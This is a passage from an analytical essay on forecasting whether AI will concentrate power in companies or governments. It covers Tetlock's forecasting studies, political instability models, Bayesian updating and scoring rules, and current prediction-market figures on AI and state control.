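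The calculation also covers only one route to the outcome. If power could become concentrated through any of three independent routes, each with a 33 percent chance, the chance of it happening through at least one is about 70 percent. In practice the routes will overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Still, someone can reasonably doubt each detailed story about how AI will concentrate power and think it likely that AI will do so somehow.

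### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of political forecasting and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Most questions had three possible answers. A country's growth rate, for example, might stay within its recent range, rise above it or fall below it. Tetlock then compared the estimates with what happened.

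As a group, the experts did barely better than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance. They did worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue, and far worse than formal statistical models. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. They were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than well-informed people from other fields.

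The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they knew. In Tetlock's terms, borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, "hedgehogs" explained most events with one big idea, while "foxes" combined several and changed their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields, where they knew enough to find support for their big idea almost anywhere. Journalists tended to prefer hedgehogs, and the experts they often consulted were less accurate than others.

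Structural theorists are often hedgehogs by this definition, and several of the famous forecasts above fit the pattern. But Tetlock graded people, so his study doesn't show that their theories were false. He also found that hedgehogs' willingness to make extreme predictions occasionally let them predict an unlikely event that foxes missed. A reader who hears only about those successes will overestimate how well hedgehogs forecast.

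Burnham forecast by extending current trends. Orwell criticized this method, but it predicted better than most of the experts Tetlock studied. Burnham's mistake was to use it with great confidence in the middle of a world war, when trends were unusually likely to reverse.

### A structural model that forecast well

The strongest evidence against general pessimism comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises two years ahead. They identified 141 such crises between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so crises began in only about 1.9 percent of country-years.

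Because crises are so rare, they used a method that doctors use for rare diseases. They compared each country that was two years from a crisis with three randomly chosen countries that stayed stable, from the same region and in the same year. They tried a large number of variables and kept four:

- the type of political regime
- infant mortality compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major civil or ethnic conflicts
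- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority

Regime type was the most powerful predictor. The most dangerous kind was a partial democracy split between uncompromising factions, where the odds of a crisis were more than 30 times those in an otherwise similar full autocracy. The model correctly classified over 80 percent of both the crises and the stable cases. In the same test, a model using the variables from Fearon and Laitin's well-known article on civil war classified about 71 percent correctly.

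Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well the model would have served an analyst who started using it in 1994. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they fitted it only to earlier data and ranked the world's countries by risk. Of the 21 crises that began in those years, 18 were in countries the model had ranked in the riskiest fifth.

| | Crisis two years later | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Riskiest fifth** | 18 | 233 |
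| **All others** | 3 | 992 |

A country in the riskiest fifth was about 24 times as likely to have a crisis as one outside it, but its chance of one was still only 7 percent (18 ÷ 251). Each year the model would have listed about 25 countries, fewer than two of which were heading for a crisis. Such a list helps an analyst decide which countries to watch, and it is compatible with Kuran's claim that the revolution itself will come as a surprise.

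The model differed from the seven forecasts in several ways. It covered a kind of event that the researchers had defined in advance and that had happened more than a hundred times. It looked only two years ahead and could be updated every year. It estimated each country's level of risk but didn't predict who would take power. The researchers chose its variables by how well they predicted, and dropped some that were statistically significant but didn't improve its predictions. Theories of AI and power have almost none of these advantages, since they usually concern a single event that has never happened.

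*When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* (Northcott, 2017) argues that social scientists should put predictive success first, even if it means giving up on mechanisms, because a mechanism that doesn't predict doesn't explain either. In the American presidential election of 2012, for example, several forecasters picked the right winner in every state by combining opinion polls, which measure how people plan to vote but not why. The best models based on underlying causes, such as economic growth, miss the governing party's share of the vote by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Barack Obama won by about 4 points, so a model that was off by 2.5 points in his share, and therefore by 5 in the gap between the candidates, could have picked the wrong winner. But polls are most accurate just before an election, and there is no equivalent of a poll for who will hold power after AI has transformed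 the economy. Anyone who wants a forecast decades ahead has little choice but to use a mechanism, and should expect a large error.

A model that has forecast well may not continue to do so. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the Task Force's model over other periods and found that its accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. It did relatively poorly in later years, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 do not fully explain the decline. One possible reason for the peak is that Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, so they gave their imaginary analyst of 1994 a model designed with knowledge of most of the following decade. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude more broadly that the causes of instability change over time.

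The Task Force's overall record is still good by the standards of the field. According to slides from the consultancy Parus Analytics, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of "superforecasters", the most accurate volunteers in a later forecasting tournament in which Tetlock led a team. The slides describe the superforecasters, too, as foxes rather than hedgehogs.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

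A forecast about who will gain power can change the outcome, because people who see it coming may act to prevent it. The essay *Large predictions in history* lists this among the reasons such predictions fail. Theories of power are particularly exposed to this problem because they predict that some people are about to lose.

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example of a prediction that changed the outcome. Marx had predicted that wealth would become concentrated and workers would grow poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, which helped persuade workers to form unions and bargain together. Their bargaining slowed the trend. In Germany, Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists.

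OpenAI is the clearest example among the seven cases. Its founders believed Google might win the race to build AI, so they started a rival, which is one of the main reasons Google doesn't dominate AI today. American export controls on chips are a less certain example. The United States imposed them partly out of fear that China would overtake it in AI, and they made that harder, but nobody knows whether China would have taken the lead without them.

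A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose a monopoly has a 60 percent chance if nobody acts and a 20 percent chance if the government intervenes. Suppose also that the more worrying the published forecast, the more likely the government is to intervene, so that a forecast of *p* leads to intervention with probability *p*. The true chance of a monopoly is then

0.6 × (1 − *p*) + 0.2 × *p* = 0.6 − 0.4*p*

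If the forecaster publishes 60 percent, the true chance drops to 36 percent. But if she publishes 43 percent, the true chance is also about 43 percent, so her forecast remains accurate after people react to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a forecast exists whenever people's reaction varies smoothly with what they read. Finding it requires knowing how they will react, which may be harder than predicting the original trend.

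Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. If American officials believe that a government AI project is inevitable and that China will start one first, they have a reason to start their own. If Aschenbrenner's forecast comes true, that might be partly because he made it.

Self-defeat is also a convenient excuse, since anyone whose forecast fails can say that the warning worked. The excuse is credible only with evidence that people changed course because of the forecast. The emails of OpenAI's founders provide such evidence, but Burnham's defenders have none. The investors who took power back from managers in the 1980s bought badly run companies because their shares were cheap, and they would have done so without his forecast.

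## How to state a theory of AI power so that it can be tested

Burnham's defenders can still argue for him after eighty years partly because he never said how much regulation would count as state control. Many current theories about AI are similarly vague, but they can still be made precise before the results come in. One such theory is that scale will leave one AI developer in control. It doesn't specify which developer, what it would control or by when, so its supporters could go on believing it whatever happened. The example below turns it into a forecast that could fail, using fictitious thresholds, dates and probabilities.

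Theorists have to state their predictions in advance. After an election, several explanations usually fit the result, and the result alone doesn't show which is right. Northcott points out in *Prediction, history and political science* that many pundits can explain five elections afterwards, but few can predict all five. He also argues that an accurate forecast doesn't by itself reveal the cause of an outcome, because many things change at once in politics. For instance, one developer could end up in control because its rivals' investors panicked, and scale might have mattered little. A good test therefore checks the steps a theory predicts as well as the outcome.

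### From a slogan to a forecast

The author starts by writing the mechanism as a chain and finding something to measure at each link. In CSET's *Future Indices*, researchers at Georgetown University did this for scenarios about US–China tension and the AI industry. They split each scenario into near-term predictors and gave every predictor at least one metric that a crowd could forecast. For the theory about scale, the chain might look like this:

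| Link | Measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Better models keep getting more expensive to build | Cost of the largest training runs | Leaves out failed experiments and salaries |
| 2. The developer with the most revenue uses the most compute | Each developer's share of the compute used for frontier models | Public figures often show who owns the chips, not who uses them |
| 3. Its models pull ahead | Months of lead on a broad capability index | Covers only models that outsiders can test |
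| 4. Customers move to it and rivals give up | HHI for frontier models, and the number of developers left | A new rival with a rich backer could still enter |
| 5. Customers and governments can no longer refuse its terms | Who gives way in open disputes | The weaker side may not dare to start a dispute |

The second link is easy to test with the wrong figure. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, but these companies rent much of it to others, including rival developers. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* adds that the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory own roughly a third of the world total, but that it is unclear how much of this goes to the laboratories themselves. A theorist who counted only the compute each company owns could conclude that Amazon leads in AI development,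 even though its customers build better models.

For the third link, a lead in months is the time since the leader first reached its closest rival's current score. At the recent pace of progress, a 12-month lead equals about 14 points on Epoch AI's capability index. If progress doubled in speed, the same 14 points would be a six-month lead. Anthropic uses this measure for countries when it argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. But a month of lead doesn't always give the same amount of power, since any lead would matter more if AI sped up AI research.

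With these measures, the author can state the forecast's direction, timing, actor and form separately. On direction, the theory predicts that the best released model will be at least 12 months ahead of the best one from any other developer. On timing, it predicts this gap at every quarter-end in 2029. Checking four times is safer than checking once, because one company's release can create a lead that the next company's release erases. The actor is whichever company earned the most from AI models in 2026, since scale should favour it. On form, the leader will still be a private company that decides for itself what to train. If the government took command of it, the forecast would be wrong about form even if the gap appeared.

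Ordinary words in the forecast need definitions too. One definition of "leading lab", in *Long list of AI questions*, covers any lab that has done a training run in the past two years using at least a hundredth as much computation as the largest run ever. By that definition, a forecast that only one leading lab will remain would almost certainly fail, even if one lab were far ahead of the others.

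A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran into this problem. Between April and June 2026, it asked foreign-policy experts to place the frontier AI of 2035 on a scale from two or three capable developers to dozens. Someone who expected eight developers could have put the slider almost anywhere. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46 percent expected few developers and 54 percent expected many, with only 10 percent near the middle. Their shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, says the likely explanation is a clash between the theory that better models will keep needing more compute and the theory that breakthroughs will make them cheap. But *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* allows that respondents may just have understood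 "diffusion" differently.

The author should also say what would cancel the forecast. In this example, it would be cancelled if governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, or if a war stopped most chip production in Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips. In either case, we wouldn't learn whether scale favours the leader when companies are free to pursue it. A new law on safety testing isn't on the list, so nobody can use one in 2030 to excuse a failed forecast. The list has to be short, and the author should estimate how likely these events are, because a forecast with an 80 percent chance of cancellation would probably never be tested.

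The next step is to state a rival theory. We can draw one, the catch-up theory, from Goldstein and Salib's argument that followers can cheaply copy last year's achievements. Both theories predict rising training costs, so rising costs wouldn't help anyone choose between them. They differ on the third link, because if copying stays cheap, no developer should keep a lead of 12 months.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the forecast came true. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a person who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. A question about planned American data centres on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open comes close to passing, because the organisers will take the answer from a specific column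 of an Epoch AI table at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 18 December 2026. A forecast for 2029 would also need a substitute source in case Epoch AI stops publishing its index, and a referee whom both sides accept.

A precise rule for resolving a forecast can exclude an event that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. That followed the rule, but anyone who looked only at the answer would miss a striking use of state power over an AI company.

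### What the result would tell us

Suppose the scale theory gives the 12-month gap a 70 percent chance, the catch-up theory gives it 20 percent, and no such gap appears. The scale theory had given that outcome a 30 percent chance and its rival 80 percent. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one theory than under another:

0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

We update by multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely started with odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 0.375 to 1. As a probability, that is

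0.375 / (1 + 0.375) ≈ 27%

If the gap had appeared, the ratio would have been 3.5 (0.70 / 0.20), and the same person would have moved to 78 percent.

A believer who started at 90 percent would drop only to 77 percent after the miss. Three independent misses of the same strength would bring the believer down to about 32 percent, but quarterly readings of one gap are not independent, because a company that trails in March will probably still trail in June. The calculation also assumes that one of the two theories is right. If both are wrong, we learn only which did better.

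The Brier score rates the forecasts themselves. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better:

Scale theory: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Catch-up theory: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. One bad score doesn't prove much, since a forecaster who rightly says 70 percent will still get 0.49 three times in ten. Over many forecasts, though, honest forecasts score better on average. If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecaster who says so will average 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90 percent will average 0.25.

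These formulas don't make anyone change their mind. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want rival schools to design tests together and to announce beforehand how much each possible result would change their views. Reviewers would mark down anyone who broke that commitment without a testable reason. Burnham and his critics never made such an agreement, which is one reason people still argue over whether fund managers count as managers in his theory.

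### Measures for states, workers and voters

The HHI suits claims about markets, but a company could have the whole market and still obey every court order. Political power therefore needs a separate measure, such as how often officials back down in open disputes with the company. Hadshar notes that no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, which gives a benchmark for bigger economic claims, such as that one company will outgrow everyone else.

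Legal control is a suitable measure for testing theories about states. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, has unusually detailed rules. One way for a company to count as fully nationalised is to meet most of a list of conditions, including that all its staff become federal employees with security clearances, that the government appoints or approves its executives, and that the government owns and classifies all its research. A milder category requires at least two of three kinds of direct federal oversight. Such tests are fairly easy to judge, but they can miss informal power. For example, a company that drops a project after a call from the White House wouldn't count as nationalised, even though the government got its way.

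Labour's share of income is the natural measure for theories about workers. Trammell and Patel think this share could rise for years before it collapses, so a forecast for a fixed date might fail even if their theory was right. They could instead tie the forecast to a stage of automation, for example by predicting the share five years after machines can do 95 percent of paid tasks. But people would then argue about when that stage had arrived.

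Democracy indices are well suited to testing claims about citizens' influence. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which rates two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert on the institute's panel expects about the same number in 2040, but sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the other eight will become authoritarian by then if AI progress is rapid. Comparing the two forecasts is more useful than looking at either alone, since a democracy can collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. But the index rates countries' political systems, not companies, so if a company gained great influence over an elected government without changing how elections work, the country's rating might hardly move.

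### Forecasts that take decades to settle

Tetlock and colleagues have some of the only systematic evidence on political forecasts over 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 they asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 also which borders would change. By 2022 they could score the answers:

| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
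| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists did clearly better than other well-educated forecasters on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, where errors also grew about two and a half times as fast over time. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. They suggest that specialists did better on weapons because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes borders change. Theories about AI and power include questions of both kinds, since how much compute a model needs is more like the weapons question, while whether a government will obey the company that built the model is more like the border question.

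Forecasters look for early indicators so that they don't have to wait 25 years to find out whether a prediction was right. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, describes a good indicator as a question whose answer should make two people who disagree about the distant outcome more likely to agree.

We can compare indicators by how much learning the answer would change the mind of someone who starts with even odds between the two theories. On average, that person's estimate moves by half the difference between the theories' probabilities. In the worked example, the theories give the 12-month gap probabilities of 70 and 20 percent, so the average move is 25 percentage points. Now suppose they give 95 and 90 percent to the claim that some training run will cost over $10 billion by 2029. The average move is then only 2.5 points, so training costs are one-tenth as informative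 as the gap in this example, even though they make headlines.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about the danger from AI. This produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answers about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average interview question that would resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as the AI questions that drew the most activity on two forecasting platforms. The result suggests that popular questions can be poor tests of a theory, although only eight people made the estimates and the subject was extinction rather than power.

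Opposing camps may also need different indicators. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people worried about AI cared most about results in alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Similarly, in a debate about AI monopoly, a supporter of the scale theory might want to see the leader's unreleased models, while a critic might wait for a large customer to try to leave and fail.

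Some questions have no good early indicator. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* discusses reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements. Organisers can then pay or rank them within weeks. However, a forecaster who correctly guesses a mistake shared by the whole group also gets a good score.

### Irreversible outcomes and warnings

If one company or government gained permanent control, scoring the forecast afterwards would be of little use. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration helps because we can test whether somebody is using AI to gain power, and look for signs that they are disempowering others, before they entrench that power.

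The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence against a theory that predicts one. Suppose one theory gives a 2 percent chance of an irreversible takeover each year and another says it can't happen. The first theory implies a 40 percent chance within 25 years (1 − 0.98²⁵). But ten years without a takeover have a probability of 82 percent under the first theory and 100 percent under the second, so someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would still give the first a 45 percent chance of being right. Evidence about the steps towards a takeover would be far more informative.

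The Brier score also works badly for rare disasters. If one happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1 percent scores 0.998, almost the same. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such events. The score is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the two forecasters would score 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who had called the disaster impossible would receive an infinite penalty.

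Many writers on AI and power want to prevent what they describe, and it seems unfair to mark them wrong if people listen. They can avoid this by publishing one forecast for a world in which nobody acts and another for a world in which, say, Congress passes a particular law. If the law passes, only the second forecast counts. The first remains untested, which is a loss, but the author can't decide afterwards that the law explains why the forecast failed.

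A warning can also be right to give when the disaster is unlikely. Suppose people judge permanent rule by one company to be 1,000 times as bad as taking some precaution. The precaution is then worth taking if it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.8. Hadshar adds that fast AI progress and deliberate concealment could make it harder for people to see what is happening while they can still stop it, which is a reason to act early.

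If the harm is large enough, this argument can justify almost anything, including precautions that themselves concentrate power. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 43 percent thought that a binding international treaty would leave frontier AI in fewer hands. A precaution that takes 0.2 points off the risk of rule by a company but adds 0.2 points to the risk of unchecked rule by a government achieves nothing. Hadshar herself says that badly executed plans could backfire. Two of the measures she considers promising are audits for whether somebody has trained a model to serve their own interests, and better security inside AI companies. Neither requires giving a new authority control of the technology, so both seem fairly safe even if the warning turns out to be mistaken.

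People who issue warnings should still say what evidence would reassure them. For example, someone who gave a single-company takeover a 5 percent chance should lower that estimate if AI were doing most AI research and the leading company still never got more than a few months ahead.

### The forecasts on record

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual problems with expert surveys: the wording influences the answers, the people who respond may be unrepresentative, and suggested figures pull estimates towards them. Asking the same people repeatedly doesn't solve all these problems, but it can show who changes their mind sensibly in response to new evidence.

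In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Experts who underestimate AI's progress that badly may also underestimate how soon it will affect who has power. In the same survey, the median expert gave an even chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion by the end of 2032. The appearance of such companies would be a good early indicator for the claim that AI will let tiny groups do what once took thousands of people.

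LEAP has had wording problems too. Its first report gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the panel had been asked what share of its members would later say that this scenario fitted best. Forecasting that 23 percent of members will choose the rapid scenario means expecting most of the panel to judge that it didn't happen, whereas giving it a 23 percent chance only means thinking it unlikely. The organisers corrected the report after a reader objected, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

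Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Its questions about AI and power include Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024). On Kalshi, people bet money on a similar question about government control, and Octagon AI tracks the price.

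| Question | Probability | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Will the group that develops the first AGI be part of a for-profit company? | 87% | Metaculus, October 2026 |
| Will that group be part of a government project? | 11% | Metaculus, October 2026 |
| Will the US government take control of an American AI company or project before 2029? | 20% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Will it take operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030? | 34–43% | Kalshi, April 2026 |
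| Will a single AI company dominate the world economy five years after AGI? | 6% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Will an AI company be a military power five years after AGI? | 6% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Will the US, Britain or the EU restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030? | 50% | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |

The two figures on government control are not directly comparable. Kalshi's question allows an extra year, and its price dates from after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, while the Metaculus figure predates the dispute. Kalshi's price also fell nine points on 16 April and rose nine on 18 April, and Octagon AI found no news to explain the rise.

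Some of these questions attract few forecasters. The forecast for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) was 3 percent in July 2025, with 58 forecasters, and later rose to the 6 percent in the table. With so few people, a few newcomers or changes of mind could account for the difference. Only 28 people had predicted the share of Americans in work five years after AGI, and their median was 39.7 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in recent years. The median forecast for America's Gini coefficient at that point, from 29 people, was 48.7, up from about 42 now. If both forecasts were right, a third of today's jobs would be gone but inequality would have risen only moderately. That would probably require a lot of redistribution or much wider ownership of capital. Yet forecasters put only a 1 percent chance on the use of a "windfall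 clause", a promise by AI companies to share enormous profits.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked about government control in a more useful way. Participants in its workshop estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AIR-10, its name for a very advanced kind of AI. The full report, *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, gives an average of 34 percent if an American project gets there first by 2035. IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development* divides this by form:

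- a consortium led by the government: 14 percent
- a single private contractor: 9 percent
- a government laboratory: 4 percent
- a nationalised company: 4 percent
- a private company under legal compulsion: 3 percent

Readers can therefore apply their own definition. Someone who doesn't count a contractor as government control can subtract 9 points and get 25 percent. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. Subject experts gave a higher figure than forecasters, 40 percent compared with 28 percent.

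A probability is much less useful when the question is vague. Manifold users gave a 64 percent chance to *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, meaning long enough for it to become more powerful than any government. Very few people had traded, the question's author will decide the answer, and one commenter asked for help defining "superintelligence".

Most of the clearer questions are about who will build AGI or whether a government will step in. None of those in the table covers how far ahead the leading developer will be, whether its largest customers could leave, or who would give way if it defied a court, although the theories differ most on these later links in the chain. A platform could add a question about the 12-month gap now, since Epoch AI already publishes the scores needed to settle it.
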